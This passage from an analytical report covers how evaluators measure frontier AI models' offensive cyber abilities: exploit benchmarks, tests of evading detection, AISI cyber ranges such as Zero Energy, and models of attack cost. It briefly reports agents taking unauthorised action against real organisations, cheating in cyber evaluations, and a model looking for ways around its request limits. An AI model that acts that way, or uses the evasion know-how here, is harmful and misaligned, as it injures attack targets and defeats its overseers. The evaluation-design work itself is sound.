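The 86 successes do not represent 86 newly discovered flaws, because some challenges use old versions of products with known flaws, and one flaw might be enough to solve several challenges. But Irregular reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database, let Astra run commands on the server. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read.

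In a third case, Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and exploited it to run its own code. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which isolates the process that handles web pages. With normal settings, an attacker would also need to escape that sandbox to take over the computer. The result is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit an unknown flaw, but not that it could combine flaws to compromise the browser with the sandbox on.

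ExploitBench has a similar gap because it tests the V8 engine without the full browser around it, though it keeps V8's internal sandbox on. Since the words "browser" and "sandbox" appear in both sets of results, a reader could easily think that Astra passed the same barriers in each.

### One model, several scores

The tests OpenAI and Irregular had run on Astra by September 2026 show how much the choice of test affects the results. One was OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges based on software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws in the set were previously unknown.

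| Test | What Astra started with | What counted as success | Score | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A published flaw and its patch | Running its own code in V8 in at least one of five attempts | 100% | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code | Capturing a flag | 10 of 22 (45%) | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | A published flaw and an input that triggers it | Capturing a flag through that flaw | 42.4% | OpenAI |
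| New V8 test | A recently disclosed flaw | Running its own code in V8 and Chrome | 39.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | A real product | Reaching a set goal | 86 of 226 (38%) | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, Elite only | A real product, predicted to be extremely difficult | Reaching a set goal | 0 of 7 | Irregular |

A made-up example shows how such differences can arise. Suppose an attacker wants to take over a computer when its owner opens a web page. The attacker has to exploit a flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine and then escape the browser's outer sandbox. A model can exploit every published engine flaw it is given, and it finds and exploits an unknown one in 40% of attempts. In 10% of those successful attempts, it also escapes the outer sandbox.

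This model scores 100% on a test of published engine flaws, 40% on a test of unknown flaws with the outer sandbox off, and 4% with the sandbox on. Even at a 4% success rate, an attacker practising on a private copy of the browser would have an 87% chance of producing at least one complete exploit in 50 independent attempts.

OpenAI's experts have seen Astra combine flaws in this way. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the sandbox, although the experts then found that their version of the browser lacked some normal protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained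 full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

These results seem to conflict with those of Irregular, which saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. Astra may also have had more time and more subagents in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's results are better evidence of what Astra can do with generous resources, but two successes on targets that OpenAI chose do not give a success rate. FrontierCyber is better for comparing models, because it gave both models the same 226 challenges.

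Some benchmarks score combinations of flaws directly. *PACEbench* has separate scenarios for exploiting a single flaw, exploiting a chain of flaws and attacking a defended system, so evaluators can see where a model's success rate falls. A simple next step for Astra would be to repeat the seven Elite challenges with 64 subagents and 41 hours per challenge, the total length of OpenAI's browser test. If Astra solved several, its earlier failures were probably due to limited resources. If it still solved none, that would strengthen the case that some real products are beyond its abilities.

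## Tests of evading detection

Evasion means acting on a system without its defences detecting or identifying the attacker. An exploit can work and still set off an alarm. Evasion has four parts, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

| Part of evasion | How Pellow might catch the intruder | What a test could record |
|---|---|---|
| Not triggering automated defences | Endpoint protection blocks the malware | Alerts and blocked actions |
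| Not being noticed by people | An analyst questions a login at three in the morning | Whether and when an analyst starts investigating |
| Not being traced | Investigators link the theft to a known group | Whether investigators name the right attacker |
| Staying in place after discovery | Staff change the stolen passwords and close every way back in | How long the attacker keeps access once defenders respond |

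These parts can conflict. Switching off endpoint protection stops its alerts, but an analyst may wonder why a computer has stopped sending them. Installing several backdoors helps an intruder keep access after being discovered, but it also gives defenders more to find.

### Why evasion is harder to test than exploitation

An evasion score depends on both the model and the defence it is tested against. The same network scan might alert a bank's security team within minutes but leave no record at Pellow. A model that evades one product on its default settings may fail against another product, or against the same one after a careful administrator has adjusted it.

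Defences also change as their makers add detection rules, so a method that worked in March may fail in June. Evaluators can freeze the defence to compare two models fairly, but the frozen version gradually becomes less like what companies use. Running the newer model against both the frozen and current versions would solve this, but would require extra runs.

Most tests also let a model raise alarms without penalty. The 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as one weakness of CTFs. AISI announced in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but reported in July that its ranges still had no active defenders or penalties for alerts. Zero Energy only partly fills this gap, since it has no security team.

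An agent has no reason to avoid triggering alarms if the test doesn't penalize it for them. If it triggers many, the evaluator learns how it tends to behave but very little about how well it can evade detection.

A lack of alerts may mean that the monitoring is broken rather than that the model evaded it. Before the test, evaluators should run a deliberately noisy attack and check that it triggers alerts.

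### Irregular's Atomic Challenges

Irregular builds evasion challenges in which a model has to complete a task without being caught by monitoring systems, such as endpoint protection. This mainly covers the first part of evasion. The challenges belong to a suite of 22 short tasks, the Atomic Challenges, which also tests network attack and vulnerability research. Irregular reports these average success rates:

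| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since it never failed on the other two kinds of task, both unsolved challenges must test evasion. Astra averaged 52% on evasion even with those two zeros, so there must be at least five evasion challenges if each counts equally. It would have averaged 87% on the three it solved if there were five, or 65% on the eight it solved if there were ten.

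Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between 52% and 100%, but it could easily make it hard to detect any difference between the two models. Irregular does not give the number of evasion challenges or attempts. If there were seven challenges with ten attempts at each, the margin of error on the difference between the models could be as much as 17 percentage points either way. Astra might be noticeably better at these tasks than Sol, or somewhat worse.

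The evasion challenges may also be harder than the rest. If half were easy and the other half nearly impossible, two models of quite different ability could both score about 50%. Irregular could show how hard the challenges are by publishing the success rate for each one and having human experts attempt the same set.

There is still a good case that the weakness is real. Astra did far better than Sol on FrontierCyber, so its general hacking ability had clearly improved. On evasion, it scored only one point higher than Sol, out of a possible 49. A model hiding from a detector often gets no feedback until the detector has caught it, whereas a model developing an exploit can watch the program crash, adjust its input and try again.

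Gemini 2.0 Flash's results fit this explanation, since it did far better at one evasion task when it could see how the detector worked. Irregular could let Astra see how its detector works too. A large rise in Astra's score would suggest that it can avoid detection once it knows what triggers it. If the score stayed near 52%, the difficulty would lie in carrying out the task.

In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash's best skill was operational security, where it solved 40% of the challenges at least once. Astra's 52% is an average success rate, so although Irregular built both sets of challenges, the two figures do not show a 12-point improvement. The change in ranking probably has more to do with how quickly models improved at exploitation.

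### Ranges with defences that respond

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on eight simulated company networks. Four of the networks require evasion. Some run software that blocks common malicious files, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

The agents coped fairly well with the blocking software. When it deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. They were much worse at staying unnoticed. They repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch, and triggered warnings in the activity logs.

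Liu and colleagues don't score evasion separately or count alerts, so we can't tell how noisy the agents were. They also encouraged noise by prompting the agents to "iterate aggressively", use as much of their budget as possible and favour reaching many machines. A human tester with the same instructions would probably set off alarms too.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is a better test of ability because its attacking agent was told to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. The agent still scanned networks and guessed passwords so heavily that the AI defender easily noticed it. The researchers warn that their results therefore probably overestimate how well the defender would detect a more careful attacker.

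*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker, imitating one of five known hacking groups, and the defender had 30 minutes to prepare. The attackers broke into a company network in all ten attempts, but their ten attacks on a more strictly segmented military network all failed or ended in stalemate.

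The defender noticed the attacker in 13 contests, taking between 8 minutes and about two hours. Scanning and password guessing usually gave the attacker away. Three contests have no usable detection time. The paper's text reports three more in which the defender never noticed anything, but its list of individual contests shows four.

Early detection did not reliably protect the network. In the contest with the fastest detection, the attacker still took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. In another, an attacker took over the whole company network in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. The best protection was to divide the network and change the default passwords on security tools before the attack began.

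In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took control of the defenders' own management software and sent commands through it. Balassone and colleagues call this an emergent form of stealth, because the commands looked like ordinary administration. But the attackers may have used the software only for the control it gave them. In that case the stealth was accidental, and the same models may not be stealthy on a network without such software.

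These contests also offer some evidence on tracing attacks to those responsible. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques that the attackers used on the company network appear in MITRE's profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly blame the wrong group. But many groups use the same techniques, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as how well each attack matches the profiles of the other four groups. All five attackers also started in the same way, which would make them hard to tell apart but would not point to any particular group. Real investigators can also use other evidence, including payments and rented servers.

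Alias Robotics, the main developer of the contests, also makes one of the two defending models, so it would be valuable for another organisation to repeat them. AISI ran a smaller exercise on real infrastructure, in which AI models looked for weaknesses in its own cloud test environment. AISI's improved monitoring flagged repeated attempts to use credentials and some unexpected traffic. This fits the pattern of noisy agents, but one exercise is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

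### Judging the attacker's conduct

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) scores the attacker's behaviour instead of counting alerts. Its 14 tasks are based on mistakes that AI agents made during real security testing, such as leaking a password into the target's records. Each task has a careful solution and a careless one, and the prompt does not favour either. Three language models read the full record of each run and vote on whether the agent was careful enough.

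| Model | Solved | Solved carefully | Careful share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | 85% |

The last column, calculated from the published results, separates carefulness from hacking ability. Trinity was careful in 85% of the runs it solved, but it solved so few that it tied for the lowest overall score. It may have looked careful because it solved mostly the easier tasks.

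The transcripts suggest that some failures came from poor judgement. In one run, Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but this referred to saving its limited number of requests. In another, Sol responded to a limit on its requests by looking for ways around it. A human intruder trying to stay hidden would probably have slowed down.

The scores are only loosely related to detection. Dawson and Wood count deleting the target's data as a failure of stealth, although a criminal might do that deliberately. The test set-up also stopped any command after 30 seconds, even though some tasks required a 60-second wait, and this may have led agents to the careless solution. Sol had to run with its reasoning switched off, so its low score may understate its ability.

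Three models, Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, judged the runs and also took the test themselves. Each pair of judges agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, but no human experts checked the verdicts. The judges could agree and still make the same mistakes about what a security team would notice.

### How to score evasion

The most useful comparison is between a model's success rates on the same attack with and without monitoring. If a model reaches its goal in 80% of unmonitored runs but 20% of monitored ones, it keeps a quarter of its success rate. Another model might fall from 30% to 24% and keep four-fifths. The second model is much better at evasion, although the two are about equally dangerous to a monitored company.

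Alias Robotics' earlier contests came close to this design. Adding an AI defender lowered the attackers' success by 0 to 55%. But a defender that changes passwords before the attack makes the network harder to break into even if it never detects anyone. Evaluators therefore need three versions of each range: one without monitoring, one where monitoring only records, and one where defenders can respond. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on AISI's hardest range, 50 runs of each version would cost about $25,000.

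The version that only records is the best place to count alerts, because nobody interrupts the attack. Evaluators should divide the alerts by the number of steps completed, or a model that gives up early will look stealthy. Small differences per step matter in a long attack. If each step has an independent probability *d* of exposing the attacker, the chance of staying hidden for *n* steps is:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

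Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones, an attacker with a 2% risk of detection per step would stay hidden about 52% of the time. With a 5% risk this falls to 19%, and with a 10% risk to 3%. These figures are only rough estimates, because real risks vary between steps and an attacker who has got past a detector once can often do so again.

Measuring time to detection only in runs where someone noticed the attacker makes a model look easier to catch than it is. In Balassone and colleagues' 13 detected runs, the median time was 30 minutes. Counting the four undetected runs as longer than any of these raises the median to 35 minutes. Evaluators should also record when the attacker reached its goal, because an alarm after 30 minutes is nearly useless against a theft that took 20.

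None of these figures means much without the false-alarm rate, which is how often normal activity sets off the same alerts. A detector that flags everything will catch every attacker. Suppose Pellow hires analysts who can investigate 20 alerts a day, and an intruder causes two. If normal work causes another 100 and the analysts choose at random, they have about a 36% chance of investigating at least one of the intruder's alerts. If normal work causes only 10, they can investigate all 12 alerts.

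A cyber range without simulated staff produces almost no false alarms, which makes the defender's job unrealistically easy. Evaluators could add ordinary logins, file transfers and administrative work, then ask human analysts to find the attacker among this activity. They should run the test at several detector settings and publish the model's success rate and the number of false alarms for each. A company could then look up the model's success rate at a setting that produces no more false alarms than its own analysts could handle.

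## Tests of attacking a whole network

An attack involves more than exploiting a flaw and avoiding detection. After breaking into Pellow's server, the intruder had to work out where the lens designs were, find a password and use it to reach other machines. Cyber ranges test whether a model can link steps like these over many hours. In 2026, AISI reported the first completions of three of its ranges: The Last Ones in April, Cooling Tower in May and Zero Energy in December.

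### What a range adds to separate challenges

A range requires planning because the model has to choose which machines to attack on a network of, for example, twenty, which one to start with, and when to give up on one. In a CTF, the model can assume that the challenge contains a flaw and that exploiting it is the right move.

The model also has to carry information between steps. A password found on the third machine may be useful only on the fifteenth, after the model has read and written millions of tokens. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold may have to shorten or drop older material during a long run. If the scaffold drops the password, the model may spend hours looking for another one.

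Mistakes also have longer-lasting effects in a range than in a CTF. If a model crashes a service in a CTF, the next attempt can start with a fresh copy. In a range, the service may stay down for the rest of the run, and the model then has to repair it or find another route.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests these abilities by having a model carry out a full attack workflow, including planning, adapting and recovering when an intermediate step fails. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra had 59%. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, they scored 94% and 100%, so those tasks alone would have made the models look nearly equal.

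Astra's 59% doesn't prove that it has trouble linking steps, though. It scored 52% on Irregular's short evasion tasks. If every scenario included one evasion task of that difficulty, Astra would score about 52% even with perfect planning. To tell whether linking steps or evasion is the problem, an evaluator needs to know at which stage each failed run stopped.

### The arithmetic of a long attack

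If an attack has *n* steps, and a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding at each one, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole attack is *p*ⁿ. For an attack with 32 steps, like The Last Ones, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
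| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 31.5 |

The last column assumes that a run ends at the first failed step. On that assumption, a model that completes the 32-step attack 60% of the time must succeed at about 98.4% of steps, because 0.984³² is about 0.6.

These figures help explain why results on whole attacks can seem to jump. A model whose success rate per step rose from 80% to 90% would more than double its average number of steps, but it would probably still complete none of ten runs. A rise from 95% to 99% would increase its completion rate from 19% to 72%. The average number of steps is therefore an earlier warning sign than the completion rate.

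Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty. One model might complete 30% of its runs because it succeeds about 96.3% of the time at every kind of step. Another might always succeed at 31 steps and have a 30% chance at the remaining one. The first model would have to improve at nearly everything to become reliable, while the second needs only one skill, which a human helper might supply.

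A model that maps the network correctly at the start of a run also has an advantage at every later step. Suppose half of a model's runs start well and have a 99% success rate per step, while the other half start badly and have 91%. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the model completes 39% of its runs, twice the rate predicted in the table.

The ability to recover makes an even larger difference. If a model that succeeds at 95% of steps can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes 92% of its runs instead of 19%. In practice a second try usually helps less, because a model that failed for lack of knowledge will probably fail again. Retries also use up tokens that the model may need later, and they may raise an alarm on a monitored network.

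Evaluators therefore can't predict a range result by multiplying success rates from separate challenges. The 98.4% figure is just another way of stating the 60% completion rate and doesn't measure how well the model does at any particular step.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's experts build these ranges as attack chains, arranging hosts, services and vulnerabilities so that one step leads to the next. The chain begins at initial network access, so "end to end" means from the first foothold to the goal. The ranges therefore leave out earlier parts of the kill chain, such as preparing a malicious email and getting an employee to open it.

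| Range | What it simulates | Route | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10; later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | 7 steps | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | No planted path | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

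Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps each.

If all the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would average about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview's failed runs got further, as we would expect if the later steps were harder. But seven runs are too few to rule out chance.

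AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.37, Fisher's exact test), but a real improvement is more likely than this comparison alone suggests because the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs equipment such as pumps and turbines. The newer Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 runs, which equals a success rate of about 84% per step. The same model's rate on The Last Ones was 98.4%. Designers decide what counts as a step, and Cooling Tower's steps are probably larger or harder. Evaluators can therefore use the number of completed steps to compare two models on the same range, but not to compare one model's performance on different ranges.

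The models that failed on Cooling Tower usually got stuck in the ordinary IT steps at the beginning, not on the control system itself, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The failed runs therefore provided hardly any evidence about how well AI can attack industrial equipment, though a power company that saw only the completion rate might have concluded that AI was bad at it.

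### Steps, milestones and token budgets

Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress, but it counts a simple scan the same as a difficult exploit. Suppose the first 22 steps of The Last Ones would take a person 6 of the estimated 20 hours. A model that completed only those steps would have done 69% of the steps but 30% of the work. To correct for this, evaluators can weight each step by the time it takes a person.

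A milestone is a larger marker of progress, such as controlling a first machine, getting an administrator's account or reaching the part of the network that holds the goal. The evaluator gives credit for reaching a milestone by any route, which is fairer to a model that finds a shortcut. A model that jumps from step 8 to step 25 has skipped 16 steps but is closer to the goal than one that has completed every step up to step 20.

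Milestones are also the obvious way to score a range with no planted path, since nobody can list the steps in advance. The evaluator needs enough of them to see where runs fail, because if the goal is the only milestone, a run that fails just before reaching it scores the same as one that never started.

All these scores depend on the token budget. A model that never fails a step and uses 3 million tokens per step would complete The Last Ones with 96 million tokens. An equally reliable model that uses 3.6 million per step would reach the 100 million limit after 27 steps and count as a failure. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can solve and how fast the field seems to be progressing.

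Evaluators should therefore record why each failed run ended. A larger budget probably would not help a model that spent its last 30 million tokens repeating the same failed command. A smaller budget could also have changed the Zero Energy result. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they reached the goal.

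### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

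The prediction shows how hard it is to keep ranges ahead of models. AISI estimated earlier in the year that the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would slightly more than double while evaluators spent five months on a new range. They therefore need to design each range for the models they expect to exist when it is ready.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three parts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each is a separate forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. A forest is a self-contained installation, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research one.

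The company also has several protections, described by Help Net Security, that Pellow probably lacks. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, making it harder for an intruder to alter or read. Endpoint protection runs automatically.

Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research forest. To do so, it had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the built-in administrator's password. AISI gave the models no other guidance.

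Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate only slightly, from 100% to 92%. Sol did not solve the range in any attempt.

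With only 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 76% to 100%. The completion rates can't show which Astra model is better, but the run times suggest it is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Some news reports give a time of about five hours, which refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes.

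AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the hardened services and design experiments to test them. The models also combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, and took it as a sign that the models were better at solving problems on their own.

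The range may also explain part of the difference. On a planted path, a model can often succeed by recognising familiar kinds of flaw, so it needs to do less research. AISI could separate the two explanations by looking for the same behaviour in Sol's failed runs. If Sol also ran experiments but drew the wrong conclusions, the range would explain the new behaviour and the models' ability would explain the different results.

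The only direct comparison on Zero Energy is between the two Astra models and Sol. AISI's published results for Claude Mythos Preview come from the earlier ranges, and AISI still expects to test other companies' models. These results therefore don't show whether the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* claims.

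### What made Zero Energy easier or harder

A mistake in the range's router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check logins) without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", although the models still had no credentials.

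The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra could have broken into Pellow's first server, but much better evidence of what Astra could do after getting in. The router mistake probably does not explain why Astra did better than Sol, because Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

The lack of a security team matters just as much. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. A team would also have had plenty of time to act, since even the fastest run took more than five hours.

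AISI also had to switch off some built-in Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, keeps stored login secrets separate from the rest of the operating system. Switching it off may have made it easier for the models to collect credentials on their way to the research forest. The computers also lacked security patches released from September 2026 onwards.

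AISI could find out how much each of these limits mattered by correcting them one at a time. If GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12 runs with the faulty router and 3 of 12 with a corrected one, companies would have strong reason to focus on preventing the first break-in. If it still solved all 12 with the corrected router, companies would have more reason to worry about what happens after a break-in.

The effect of the network's size is less clear. Zero Energy is small and has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate over the years. A large network takes longer to search but is also more likely to contain an unpatched server. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

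Zero Energy also has no cloud services, although most organisations now use them to manage logins. Using them would not necessarily stop a capable model. In AISI's exercise on its own cloud test environment, one model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. However, the attack started from a valid user account, which the models on Zero Energy did not have.

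The goal was also narrower than a real thief's. An administrator's password hash would probably have given an intruder access to the company's research, but the models, unlike Pellow's intruder, didn't have to work out which files were valuable or copy them out of the network.

Other conditions made the task harder. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they could not look up information or download tools. It also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities in similar simulations, but it does not make 100% the lowest success rate to expect against real companies, because the router mistake and the lack of defenders both helped the models.

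### Keeping an agent inside the test

AISI had good reason to block internet access. It disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026. It has since changed the security of its test environments. An agent on a range has the tools and instructions to attack whatever it can reach, so evaluators have to make sure it can reach only the simulation.

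An agent can also cheat without leaving the test. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On a range, a model might attack the software that runs the simulation or find a file containing the answer. The run would then look like a success without showing that the model could attack a company.

The router mistake on Zero Energy is a borderline case. The designers did not intend it, but real companies also misconfigure their routers, and an attacker would exploit the error. AISI counted the runs and disclosed the problem. That seems better than excluding them, because the models still had to get from the internal services to an administrator's password hash. AISI plans to correct the starting position in future versions.

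### One network or many

All 23 of the Astra models' successes were on the same network, Zero Energy. More runs on it would give a more precise estimate of how reliably the models solve it, but evaluators need to test many different networks to estimate what share of company networks the models could take over.

AGENTCYBERRANGE is better suited to this purpose because it has eight simulated company networks. If a model succeeded on five and failed on three, evaluators could look for what the three had in common. Eight networks would still give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model took over all eight, the 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 100%. That interval would apply to real company networks only if the eight were a random sample of them, which is unlikely if researchers designed the eight to test particular skills.

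PACEbench varies the task instead. It has separate scenarios for single flaws and chains of flaws, which makes it easier to tell whether linking the steps adds difficulty. For example, a model that exploits 80% of single flaws would complete about 51% of chains with three flaws if the steps were independent. A score close to 51% would suggest that linking them adds little difficulty, while a score of 20% would suggest that the model loses information or plans badly.

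That comparison works only if the flaws in the chains are about as hard as the single flaws. The safest way to ensure this is to use the same flaws in both. CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges could be compared in the same way if Irregular built short tasks from the steps of its longer scenarios.

### Whether stage tests are still needed

A model that completes a whole attack has shown that it can carry out every stage of that attack and link the stages together, which separate tests of each stage cannot show. Evaluators testing a very capable model might therefore do better to start with a cyber range. If the model succeeds every time, they can skip many of the shorter tests of the skills it used.

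Skills that the range did not require still need to be tested. Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is little evidence of whether it can get into a network from outside or hide from a security team, which a company with an alert team would most want to know. Astra's 52% on evasion in Irregular's separate tests gives some reason to doubt that it would do as well on a monitored network.

Stages are even more useful for explaining failures. Sol's completion rate of zero on Zero Energy could mean that it never obtained any credentials, or that it took over two forests and got stuck at the third. In the second case, its developer should expect a slightly better model to succeed. The completion rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to examine the runs to tell them apart.

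Reading those runs takes a lot of work because a single run can contain tens of millions of tokens. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. They could use it to note when each run reached a given stage, how long it stayed there and how it ended.

Time is another reason to keep the shorter tests. At the median speeds, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a single copy of Zero Energy would take nearly eight days, and 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra would take almost three weeks. Evaluators can run several copies at once, which SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises as a service. But they may still have time for only a few runs before a model's release, and they would learn very little from a few failed runs with no breakdown by stage.

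Evaluators can combine the two approaches by starting a model partway through a range. AISI plans a simple version for the next Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs from outside and 18 of 20 from inside. Dividing 30% by 90% suggests that it breaks in about a third of the time and that the first break-in is its main obstacle. Evaluators could add further starting positions, such as an administrator's account in the corporate forest, to find out which later stages are hard.

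The division assumes that a model that breaks in by itself is then as likely to reach the goal as one that starts inside. It might do better, because it has learned about the network on the way, or worse, because it has used half its tokens. Evaluators can check by counting how many of the outside runs that got in went on to reach the goal. If far fewer than 90% did, the estimate of one in three is too low, and the model probably needs a larger budget.

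## How much AI lowers the cost of an attack

Cyber range tests show whether a model can carry out an attack, but not how much an attacker would save by using it. That depends on what the attack would have cost without the model and on several expenses the tests don't record.

### The cost of one success

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the useful figure is the cost of a success, not of an attempt. A simple estimate is:

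*C* = *a*/*p* + *L* + *I* + *qF*

Here *a* is the cost of each attempt, in tokens or working hours, and *p* is its chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average. *L* is labour the attacker does only once, such as choosing a target, and *I* is infrastructure, such as rented servers. The last term, the expected loss from getting caught, is the chance of getting caught (*q*) multiplied by what the attacker would then lose (*F*).

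Suppose, using invented figures, that Pellow's intruder values their time at $50 an hour and half of all attempts succeed. Without AI, each attempt takes 40 hours. With an agent, each attempt costs $150 in tokens and takes one hour of supervision.

| Expense | No AI | Agent | Noisier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*a*/*p*) | $4,000 | $400 | $400 |
| One-off labour | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Servers | $500 | $500 | $500 |
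| Expected loss from getting caught | $1,000 (1% of $100,000) | $1,000 (1%) | $3,000 (3%) |
| Total | $6,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 |

The agent makes each attempt ten times cheaper, but the whole attack becomes only 2.5 times cheaper because the other expenses stay the same. If the agent also sets off more alarms, the intruder loses more than half of the saving.

The loss from getting caught varies more between attackers than any other part of an attack's cost. A criminal whose government will not extradite them may have little to lose, so labour and tokens make up most of the cost. A spy agency could lose a zero-day exploit that took months to develop.

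### Google DeepMind's measures and its basket

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a drastic drop in the money, time or skill needed for attack stages that used to require a lot of it. They propose four ways to measure this drop at each bottleneck.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | Where it enters the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | How long the AI takes, compared with a person or ordinary tools | Hours of labour |
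| Success rate | How reliably the AI completes the task | *p* |
| Skill required | How much expertise the user still needs | The wage, and who can attempt the attack at all |
| Scalability | Whether the AI can repeat the task on other targets | How many attacks share the one-off costs |

An attack can cost much less per target when parts of it are reusable. If the intruder could use the same preparation and servers against 50 companies, the $1,000 for those two items would fall to $20 per company.

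Skill is the hardest of the four to measure. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest inferring it from signs such as how complex the user's prompts have to be, but a novice can copy someone else's complex prompt. None of the four measures covers the attacker's chance of getting caught, so an evaluator would have to estimate that from evasion tests.

To combine the measurements, an evaluator could reprice the team's basket of attacks for each new model, as statisticians reprice a basket of goods for a consumer price index. The benchmark also weights attack techniques by how common they are in real attacks. The result would be a cost differential score, which would be higher for models that could lower attackers' costs more.

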